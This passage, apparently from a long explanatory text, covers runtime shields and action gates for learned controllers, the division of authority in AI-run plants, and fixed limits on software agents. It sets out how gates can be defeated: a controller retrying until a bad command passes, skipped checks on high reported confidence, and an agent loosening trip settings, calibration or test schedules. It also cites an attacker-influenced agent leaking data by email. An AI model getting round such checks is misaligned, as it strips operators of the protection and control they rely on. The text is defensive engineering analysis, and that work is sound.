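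Malik attributes the improvement to combining a two-level controller with a shield. The outage test doesn't establish this, because it didn't include a two-level controller without a shield. In the combined system, the shield blocked only one action every four runs, so most of the improvement may have come from the controller.

A test on a larger grid, which the controllers had not trained on, included that missing comparison:

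| Larger grid | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Refusals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield without the two-level controller | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Two-level controller alone | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

Every version survived to the end, including the learned controller with no protection, so this test can't show that the shield prevented a failure. The shield lowered the two-level controller's peak loading from 98 to 87 per cent, but the plain learned controller peaked at 88 per cent without one. The shield-only result is hard to interpret because Malik describes that version in one place as a learned controller with a shield and in another as random actions with a shield. The study supports using a shield during outages on the small grid, but not the broader claim that learned controllers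 fail without one.

### What happens when a controller keeps trying

Malik's shield always gives the same answer for the same action in the same simulated state. Other gates use a learned model, a statistical test or a simulation with random inputs, and sometimes admit a bad command by chance. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate what happens when the controller can try again.

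Suppose the gate wrongly admits 5 per cent of bad commands, and the controller proposes one bad command after another until the gate admits one. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* bad commands gets through is

1 − 0.95^k.

This probability is 0.40 after 10 attempts and 0.92 after 50. Repeated attempts can occur without any intent to defeat the gate, because planning programs often retry after a refusal, or generate many candidates and use the best one that passes.

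The chance of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If the gate makes the same error on every command or on none, the chance stays at 5 per cent however many attempts there are. If its errors never coincide, the probabilities add up, and an error is certain within 20 attempts. Engineers rarely know which case they have, so they can infer little about the error rate of the whole system from a 5 per cent error rate per command.

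Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify the entire set of allowed commands before the controller chooses one. A command is bad if it could break a limit or leave the backup unable to recover, and the gate must control the chance that the set contains any bad command. They prove that the chance of carrying out a bad command stays within a given bound for every possible controller if and only if the chance that the set contains one stays within the same bound.

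For example, suppose the vehicle's sensor can establish only that the obstacle is between 49 and 55 metres away. The gate permits commands that are safe at every distance in that range, which means they must be safe at 49 metres. Holding speed is safe only if the obstacle is at least 50 metres away, so the gate requires braking at about 0.5 m/s² or more. An unsafe command can get through only if the obstacle is actually closer than 49 metres. Repeated requests don't change that distance, so they don't improve the controller's odds of getting an unsafe command through.

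Over a whole run, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of breaking a safety limit by

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range. Each ε is the chance that the gate calculates the allowed set wrongly at one step, and η is the remaining risk from the design, including the backup controller. If the gate's calculation is deterministic, every ε is zero. The bound has no term for the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without changing the bound. Simplex, shields and barrier functions are all special cases of this scheme, although basic Simplex assumes one proposal per step and exact knowledge of the state.

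Γ is easy to underestimate. If a machine has 13 measured quantities, each estimate has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 13 are right together only 51 per cent of the time. The estimate must also remain reliable under any controller, but an error rate measured under the old controller may not apply to a new one that takes the machine into unfamiliar states. The proof still holds after retraining, but the error rate used in it may no longer be accurate.

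### No way around the gate

The proof also requires that the controller reach the actuators only through the gate, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass condition. If 1 per cent of commands bypass the gate and a tenth of those are bad, about one command in 1,000 will be both bad and unchecked, however good the gate is.

If the gate skips its check when the controller reports high confidence, it can be bypassed without a separate wire, because a controller that always reports high confidence is never checked. The gate can safely use the controller's suggestions to narrow the allowed set, but not to widen it, because removing options from a safe set leaves a safe set, while adding them may not. Wan and colleagues prove their result for one gate on one path to the actuators, and note that the calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate paths.

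### When two states look the same

Better mathematics can't make up for missing information. Suppose the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road but at only 2 m/s² on ice. At 20 m/s, holding speed for another step and then stopping takes 50 metres on a dry road and 110 on ice, so with 105 metres left, the command to hold speed is safe only on the dry road. If the vehicle's sensors can't tell the two surfaces apart, any gate that allows the command on the dry road will allow it just as often on ice.

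Wan and colleagues express this limit as

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α (unrelated to the function in the barrier condition) is the gate's chance of error in the dangerous state, β is its chance of refusing the safe command in the harmless state, and δ measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0 and the gate errs on ice 1 per cent of the time, it must refuse the command to hold speed on at least 99 per cent of dry roads. If δ is 0.5, it must still refuse on at least 49 per cent.

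Three options remain. The operators can rule out one of the states in advance, for example by keeping the vehicle off the road in freezing weather. The gate can allow only commands that are safe in both states, or it can hand control to a backup that is safe in both. At 105 metres, full braking is safe in both because the vehicle can stop within 100 metres even on ice. A better sensor or a light test of the brakes would raise δ, much as a small trial change helped the gate on Xia's simulated grid. The formula then gives the number of needless refusals that the extra information could avoid.

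### Compared with a simple trip

The boiler's pressure switch acts only when the pressure reaches 12 psi, by putting the fire out. A barrier function could start lowering the flame at 11 psi and might never need to put it out. The hospital would keep its heat, and nobody would have to reset the switch and relight the burner.

The barrier function would need much more information than the switch does, including how fast the pressure rises at each flame setting, how much steam the hospital is drawing and how much heat the metal has stored. Engineers also rely on a model to set the switch, but they calculate the setting only once and can test it on the boiler itself.

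A small error in the model can make the finer methods fail. If the road is wet and the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the monitor still approves holding speed at 52 metres from the obstacle. Half a second later, the vehicle is 42 metres away and needs 50 to stop. It hits the obstacle at 8 m/s with the brakes fully on, even though every part of the system has followed its rules. Auto GCAS has a similar weakness because it relies, as AFRL notes, on GPS and a digital terrain database.

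Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst values within a stated range. If the vehicle may brake at only 4 m/s² and its distance reading may be 3 metres too long, it can hold its speed only if the reading is at least 63 metres, up from 50 under the original assumptions. It will then slow down needlessly on most dry days. Hobbs and colleagues describe versions of Simplex and of barrier functions that do this calculation for more complicated machines, but the guarantee covers only errors within the stated range.

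For this reason, a filter is better used alongside a trip than in place of one. The filter handles most approaches to the limit without stopping the process, while the trip uses its own sensor and not the filter's model. If the boiler's switch still trips at 12 psi with the filter running, the filter's model or measurements were probably wrong, and engineers should find the error before relighting the burner.

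## Dividing authority between learned controllers, operators and protection

On the hospital boiler, the learned controller sets the flame, the pressure switch can put it out, and only a person can reset the switch. A plant can give each of these powers to a different party. An AI said to "run" a plant may therefore have very little authority, if it can only move one valve between fixed limits, or nearly all of it, if it can also rewrite the trip setting.

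### Who may do what

A learned controller advises when it recommends a command that a person then enters or ignores. It moves a setpoint when it changes the target for a simpler controller, such as the boiler's 10 psi. Settings, unlike setpoints, belong to the protection layer. A learned controller controls directly when it positions the valve itself. Control is closed-loop when commands, whether setpoints or valve positions, take effect without a person entering them.

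Other powers concern the protection layer. These are the powers to trip the equipment, refuse a trip by preventing or interrupting it, reset the equipment afterwards, bypass the protection and change its settings. With a learned controller, it also matters who can take control back from it. The table compares an ordinary plant with four deployments described below. A dash marks a power with no documented holder.

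| Power | Conventional plant | Google data centres, 2018 | Two building complexes, 2021 | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Engineers and software | AI, from 2016 | — | AI, for six months | — |
| Move setpoints | Operators | AI, after local checks | AI, after local checks | — | — |
| Control directly | Fixed-rule controllers | Local control system | Local controllers | AI, for two valves | AI agents, for one process |
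| Take control back | Operators | Operators, or automatic failover | Fixed rules, if no action is safe | Operators | — |
| Trip | Protection layer, operators | — | — | Existing interlocks | Existing safety functions |
| Refuse a trip | Usually nobody | — | — | — | — |
| Reset | Operators, once they know the cause | — | — | — | — |
| Bypass | Maintenance staff, with a permit | — | — | — | — |
| Change settings | Protection engineers, after review | Operators, for the limits on the AI | Engineers and building managers, for the limits on the AI | — | — |

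The companies have published much more about who may command the equipment than about who may reset, bypass or adjust its protection. Yet an AI with any of the powers in the last three rows could undo a trip or prevent the next one.

### From advice to control in cooling plants

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) dates the industry's best-known result to 2016, when Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. At that stage the system only advised operators. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), operators learned some better practices from the advice, but carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. They asked for the same savings without the manual work, so Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let the system issue commands itself.

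Every five minutes, Google's data centre AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose one that met its safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a second list of limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later.

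Later writers treat these figures with caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that nobody could reproduce the 40 per cent claim and that it had not been peer reviewed. It instead cites a well-documented 17.9 per cent cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres. That cut came from model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the plant. Uptime Institute warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

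*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* calls Google's controller reinforcement learning, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case. The label matters little for the division of authority, because neural networks trained on data were choosing the commands either way.

The best public evidence comes from a later trial. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a similar algorithm on a university campus and on a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's fixed rules controlled each cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.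 Under the AI, the cooling plants used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less at the complex than under the fixed rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand.

The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of a setpoint, and 24 limits on the results, such as a water temperature. A program can enforce the first kind exactly. The second kind depends on a forecast, so the AI used several neural networks and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It kept an action only if

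average forecast + α × spread of the forecasts ≤ limit.

Suppose the water must stay below 46°F and the networks forecast an average of 45°F with a spread of 0.8°F. The AI adds α times the spread to the average, so the action passes if α is 1 (45.8°F) but is discarded if α is 2 (46.6°F). The AI checked about 100,000 candidate actions this way at each step. The building's own system then ran its safety checks and could alter the command.

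Luo and colleagues point out that the forecast limits hold only if the forecasts are right. In practice the AI broke some of them, about as often as the fixed rules did, partly because the limits themselves were flawed. Building managers could recognise a bad situation but could not list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The engineers and Trane revised the limits during the trial. Wrong limits should be revised, but by someone other than the AI, because the AI is meant to save energy and would do better on that measure if any limit that increases energy use were loosened.

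The old controller's records were also less useful for training the networks than the engineers had hoped. The fixed rules had issued the same commands so consistently that the networks learned to ignore them and forecast from weather and load alone. Their forecasts still fitted the records well. The engineers found the problem by changing a setpoint slightly and checking whether the forecast moved as physics required. Records from years of safe operation under old rules may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of commands those rules never gave.

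### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Since 2022, a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators had been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The company chose a task that conventional automation had failed to handle, and did not change the control loops that already worked.

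ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa expanded the AI's authority in stages. They first trained it on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves itself only after that review, and ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said it "was never the only safety barrier". It operated within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active.

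In the first closed-loop test, the AI ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. By the rule used earlier for trials without a demand, this result rules out only rates above about 31 takeovers a year. The later record is more persuasive. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing, and Control Global reports more than four years of routine use without problems caused by the model. Steam use fell by about 40 per cent compared with manual control.

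All of this comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The steam figure also lacks the alternate-day comparison that made the cooling trial convincing. Neither company reports how often the interlocks acted, which would show whether the AI brought the column to its limits more often than the operators had.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, several operators telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it at any moment but were unsure whether they were allowed to. An operator who has to ask permission may act too late, so before the AI takes control, a plant needs to settle whether operators may stop it without asking.

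### Newer deployments

The most advanced closed-loop case of 2025 and 2026 with public details is probably Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned agents were working together there to control acid gas removal, in which a liquid called amine strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, engineers trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. OGN News' *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* reports early reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and 5 per cent in electricity use. These figures are provisional because a detailed evaluation was still under way when the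 companies announced them.

Such controllers are also becoming ordinary products. Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard on 19 November 2026, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). At Yokkaichi, a joint team spent well over a year preparing one column, but companies that buy the function ready-made may be tempted to skip the months of human review, or to skip comparing the new way of running with the old trip settings.

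Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The AI agents there both make recommendations and take automated decisions, which makes Experion Cognition harder to classify. The plant's owner, Borouge International, calls it the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operation, although the Yokkaichi controller had by then been running for four years. The Ruwais agents do have the riskier task of resolving abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, when the plant is closer to its trips and its condition is less likely to resemble the training data.

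Other products still only advise operators. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports on agents that help operators of power and water plants resolve problems. The combustion system at the four Chinese coal plants described earlier was also advisory. Closed-loop control of industrial energy systems is much less studied, and Lademann and colleagues found very few studies of real deployments. Malik's shielded grid controller has run only in simulation.

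### What the authorities ask for

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued guidance advising against letting language models make safety decisions, mainly because the models can produce plausible but false information that an operator might act on. The agencies also state that "humans are responsible for functional safety" (physical safety), whatever tools they use.

The voluntary guidance recommends limiting active AI control without a person in the loop. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the owner should define in advance how poor the AI's output must be before that happens. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and staff should keep the skills to run the plant without them. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene. NSA (2025), one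 of the agencies, summarizes this as keeping a person in the loop for critical decisions and using fail-safe mechanisms to limit the damage.

Yokkaichi and Google's data centres meet the recommendations on fallback, but not the strictest reading of the recommendation to keep a person in the loop. A controller that acts every five minutes issues 288 commands a day. Checking each one for two minutes would take a person almost ten hours, and they would soon approve commands out of habit. Google's operators had already complained about this burden when the AI only gave advice. It is better to check each command automatically and have people decide when to widen the AI's authority, such as by moving it from advice to control.

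Nuclear regulation leaves less room for interpretation. US rules for existing reactors allow only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. The NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 outlines four levels of autonomy, from software that informs human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention. The strategy prepares the agency to review proposals for such systems but does not approve any. Under IEEE 603, the reactor safety standard, a protective action such as a trip must run to completion once it begins, and an operator must deliberately return the system to normal.

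NERC requires certified human operators in the control rooms that direct North America's high-voltage network. Its standard PRC-027 requires companies to have a defined process for developing relay settings and to check periodically that the settings still work together. Neither rule mentions learned controllers, but both assign powers that would otherwise be granted or denied to such controllers case by case.

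The EU's AI Act will add binding duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight with a way to stop the system. High-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure such as power and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment. A component can qualify as a safety component because it performs a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. A learned controller's legal status may therefore depend partly on how well separate protection contains its failures.

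### When automation should not prevail

On the boiler, the pressure switch always takes precedence. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, show why the same rule can't apply to every automatic function.

The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the angle was not too steep. The pilots could stop it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

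They could also have cut power to the tail's motor with two cut-out switches, as another crew had done on the same aircraft the day before. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so neither crew knew what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but then struggled to move the tail by hand at high speed. When power to the motor was restored, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

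Boeing added MCAS to the flight control system to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, so it was not a protection layer in the strict sense. It also had no safe state to move to. When a false reading trips a pressure switch, the burner goes out and the hospital gets cold, but each false activation of MCAS put the aircraft in more danger.

In November 2020, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved a redesign of MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its movement of the tail is limited so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. The first change makes MCAS more secure but less dependable, since the failure of either sensor now disables it. That is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without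 it. The other two changes limit the damage when both sensors are wrong.

Letting people overrule automation can also be dangerous. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling correctly started automatically. The operators cut it back because an instrument reading made them think the reactor system was too full of water, and part of the core melted. People should not be able to overrule automation if its action leads to a safe state and is based on sound measurements. When no safe state exists, its action should be small enough for a person to counter. Auto GCAS, the fighter aircraft's ground-collision system, is an example of the second case because the pilot can interrupt a recovery.

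An AI agent might seem well suited to refusing needless trips. Return to the single relay in the voting example, which trips correctly for 99 faults, misses one and trips needlessly 99 times. Suppose an agent could veto the trips and correctly stopped 90 per cent of the needless ones, but also wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the correct ones. Needless trips would fall by about 89, and missed faults would rise by about five. The veto is worthwhile only if a missed fault is less than

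89.1 / 4.95 = 18 times

as bad as a needless trip. The earlier example put that ratio at 20, so even this fairly accurate agent would do slightly more harm than good. The calculation also flatters the agent by assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the cause of the trip. If the agent's own misreading of the plant created the demand, it would probably veto the trip for the same reason.

### The power to change settings

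A protection layer constrains a learned controller only if it acts regardless of what the controller commands. This condition fails if the controller can change the trip setting, for example to 20 psi. The pressure switch may work perfectly and have its own wiring, but it then enforces a limit set by the controller. Write access to relay settings or safety logic is therefore a bypass, and it violates the no-bypass condition that proofs about action gates depend on.

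A wrong setting matters even if it lasts only a week. When set correctly, the pressurised vessel's trip fails on 1 per cent of demands. Suppose that once a year an agent raises the setting too far while fixing an unrelated problem, and someone notices a week later. The trip is then useless for about 1.9 per cent of the time, and its average probability of failure rises from 0.01 to about 0.029, which nearly triples the risk. If nobody notices, only the relief valve remains, and the expected accident rate rises from once in 10,000 years to once in 100.

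An agent can also weaken protection without touching a setting:

- If it maintains the database of line ratings, it can change what the relay loadability rules allow. The two ratings for the Sammis–Star line in 2003 differed by more than a third.
- If it schedules maintenance, it can postpone tests. Testing the vessel's trip every three years instead of every year raises its probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.03.
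- If it calibrates sensors, it can shift the pressure at which the trip acts while the dial still shows 12 psi.

None of these changes requires bad intent. An agent asked to reduce maintenance costs would see postponing the test as an obvious saving, because the harm appears only if the trip is broken when it is needed.

Letting the agent tighten settings but never loosen them suits only equipment whose needless trips do little harm. On the boiler this would be fairly safe, since lowering the trip from 12 psi to 11.5 risks only some needless shutdowns. It would not be safe on a grid. The Beck relays that started the 1965 blackout were too sensitive, and this rule would have allowed their setting.

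There is still a serious case for involving AI in protection settings, because human errors in them cause many misoperations and contributed to Spain's 2025 blackout. But an agent needs only read access to find such errors. It could compare every relay's actual setting with the approved one, or flag a line whose load was approaching its trip point, and send the list to an engineer. If the agent also proposes new settings, the engineer should recalculate them from separately maintained data, because reading only the agent's explanation is not an independent check. The relay should accept new settings only from a connection the agent can't use.

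### Protection that adapts to the grid

Keeping protection settings out of the controller's reach is easiest if they rarely change, but advocates of adaptive protection argue that fixed settings no longer suit the grid. *Adaptive Transmission System Relaying* (Horowitz, Phadke and Thorp, 1988) made an early case for relays that adjust themselves as grid conditions change. Inverters have strengthened that case because they make faults harder to recognise. A large spinning generator can feed several times its normal current into a short circuit, whereas an inverter limits its current, often to about 1.2 times normal, to protect its electronics.

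Suppose a local power line has a relay that trips on high current. While the line is connected to the main grid, a fault draws at least 2,000 amperes, and harmless surges from starting motors reach 700. A setting of 900 amperes separates the two. After a storm, the line is cut off from the main grid and runs on local solar panels and batteries, whose inverters have a combined normal current of 400 amperes. During a fault they supply only

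1.2 × 400 = 480 amperes,

so the relay never trips. A setting of 450 would catch the fault, provided that surges on the smaller network stay below it, but would trip needlessly on ordinary surges once the main grid returned. No single value works in both conditions.

The harm errors do varies too. When the grid is so strained that losing a healthy line would be as bad as missing a fault, a relay should trip only if the probability of a fault is above 50 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent in the earlier example. *Methodology for a Security/Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme Based on Data Mining* (Bernabeu, Thorp and Centeno, 2012) describes a way to adapt relays to such changes. A decision tree, which is a set of yes-or-no rules derived from data, uses measurements from across the grid to classify it as stressed or not. When the grid is stressed, relays at critical places switch from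 letting any one of them trip the line to voting on whether to trip it. The paper tests the method on a detailed simulation with about 4,000 nodes.

Others would let a learned system make the trip decision itself. In *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems* (2019), Wu, Zheng, Kalathil and Xie trained relays by trial and error on simulated local networks. The trained relays made fewer mistakes than conventional overcurrent relays. This is evidence that current and voltage readings contain information that a single threshold does not use, but it does not show that the relays would be dependable in service. As with the vessel's trip, proving a low miss rate would take thousands of real demands, and one relay faces far fewer faults than that in its lifetime.

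Critics of adaptive schemes add that the relay depends on accurate information about the grid's condition. If it wrongly registers the line as connected to the main grid, it uses the setting of 900 and misses the fault. Testing is also harder, because ten relays with four settings each have 4^10, or about a million, combinations. Engineers can study the few combinations they intend to use, but a lost signal can leave the relays in one that nobody has studied.

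Differential protection can also deal with weak fault currents because it needs no high threshold, although Chile's 2025 blackout showed how much it depends on its communication channel. Grid companies can also install spinning machines that supply fault current without generating power, at considerable expense. These alternatives weaken the claim that adaptation is unavoidable, but they don't correct a fixed setting that is already wrong for half of the grid's conditions. PRC-027 allows up to six years between checks on how relay settings work together, while a local network can separate from the main grid in seconds.

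Adaptive protection need not be learned, and it can provide most of its benefit without giving a learned controller any new authority. Engineers can calculate a few settings in advance, test each one, and store them in the relay. In the example, the breaker that connects the line to the main grid could signal its position to the relay over a wire that no controller can reach. The relay would then use the 900-ampere setting when the line is connected and the 450-ampere setting when it is isolated. Letting an AI agent choose between the two stored settings would still be risky, because each is dangerous in the wrong condition. The engineers must also decide which setting applies if the breaker's signal is lost. Choosing 450 risks needless trips while the line is connected, and choosing 900 risks leaving a live fault on the isolated network, where a fallen wire could electrocute someone.

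## Fixed limits on AI agents in software

Many AI agents work entirely in software, reading files, sending email, changing code or moving money. They act through tools, and operators can place fixed limits between an agent and its tools, much as an action gate stands between a learned controller and a valve. Most of these limits are older than AI agents, because administrators needed them to contain careless employees, faulty programs and intruders.

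A rule in an agent's instructions is not a fixed limit. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" enforcement, which may guide a model but cannot ensure that it complies. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to lead it into breaking a policy. The agent made forbidden calls in over 98 per cent of episodes when it had not been told the policy, and in 13 to 15 per cent when the policy was in its prompt. Three outside models that judged each call let violations through in 10 to 17 per cent of episodes, no clear improvement on putting the policy in the prompt.

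### What each limit stops

Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It reads invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier and issues payments.

| Limit | What it means for the payment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Its account can make payments but cannot open payroll files | It pays a false invoice |
| Sandbox | It runs on an isolated virtual machine with few files and network connections | It emails confidential data over a permitted connection |
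| List of allowed actions | It may use the payment tool but not the tool that adds users | It pays the wrong amount |
| Spending limit | It can pay out at most $20,000 a day | It wastes $20,000 every day |
| Rate limit | It can make at most ten payments an hour | All ten are wrong |
| Delayed deletion | Files it deletes stay recoverable for 30 days | Nobody notices for 31 days |
| Backups | Another system copies the company's records every night | The company loses up to a day's work |
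| Policy engine | A program compares each payment with the approved order and the supplier's bank details | The order or the bank details are false |

Permissions, sandboxes and lists of allowed actions all leave an agent able to do harm with the powers it needs for its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an agent under an attacker's influence can send out sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary.

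Spending limits cap the loss from an error but don't prevent the error. If the payment agent goes wrong on Saturday morning and someone stops it on Sunday evening, the company loses at most $40,000. Ten such agents could lose $400,000, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending, like the combined limit on a hundred solar plants that run the same controller.

Delayed deletion and backups work only if the agent cannot empty the recycling folder or delete old backups. Neither can undo a sent email or a payment.

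A policy engine can be more selective, because it checks the details of each tool call as well as the tool's name. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into such checks, which rely on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own statements. In the paper's tests, these checks took microseconds, while having a language model check each call lengthened the runs by 74 per cent. But *NOMOS* also warns that an enforcement layer without judgment will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise distinguishes a rule that always gives the same answer from a rule that is right. The Beck relay had the same problem when it tripped as specified and started the 1965 blackout.

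Crude rules can also block legitimate work. In *CT0* (2026), no attacks succeeded in 64 test runs with a guard that searched for fixed text patterns, compared with 16 without it. However, the guard also reduced the number of runs in which the agent completed its real task from 42 to 18. In protection terms, the guard was highly dependable against these attacks but had poor security, meaning it intervened when it should not have.

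### Limits on automated trading

Stock markets have the longest experience with fixed limits on fast software. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. As the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market in any of these cases:

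- The order would take the customer or the broker over a preset limit on credit or capital.
- Its price or size is outside reasonable bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period.
- It appears to duplicate another order.

The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year.

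Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it lacked such controls. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on the router's eight servers but missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

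On 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

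Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router. The router itself created the faulty orders, so those checks never examined them. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the router's output, such as one that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

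A limit on capital could also have stopped the losses, because it works without anyone knowing what has gone wrong. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to order entry. If the $6.65 billion total grew evenly, it rose by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than a second. At that rate, even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds if it had been enforced. Knight would have lost about $7 million by then, assuming its losses also grew evenly.

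Knight relied on people instead. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but staff did not generally review such messages. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router was still running, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

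The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that desk's system without considering whether other systems could also send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a settlement, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

Some firms still set their limits badly after the rule took effect. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes firms with unreasonable limits and tells firms to make sure that temporary changes revert afterwards. Forgetting to lower a limit that was raised for one busy day is much like leaving a jumper wire on a boiler switch. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* still lists unreasonable thresholds among FINRA's findings.

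AI agents are beginning to trade for ordinary investors. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that members of Congress have asked the SEC who is responsible for these trades. The market access rule partly answers that question, because it puts the limits under the broker's control whether a person or a program chose the order.

### When a limit halts the whole market

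Exchanges also have limits that apply to everyone. A price band prevents trades too far above or below a stock's recent average price, and trading in that stock pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

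These halts are meant to give traders time to think and find buyers. Critics fear a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it. The best recent evidence comes from March 2020, when the market halted four times early in the Covid-19 crisis. No such halt had occurred since 1997, as IFLR's *PRIMER* notes. Pauses in single stocks were far more common. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* counts about 816 on 16 March alone.

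Researchers disagree about what happened just before the halts. The exchanges' trade association, WFE, found that traders tended to avoid trading aggressively, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. That would fit a magnet effect, but prices could also fall faster and faster in a panic without one.

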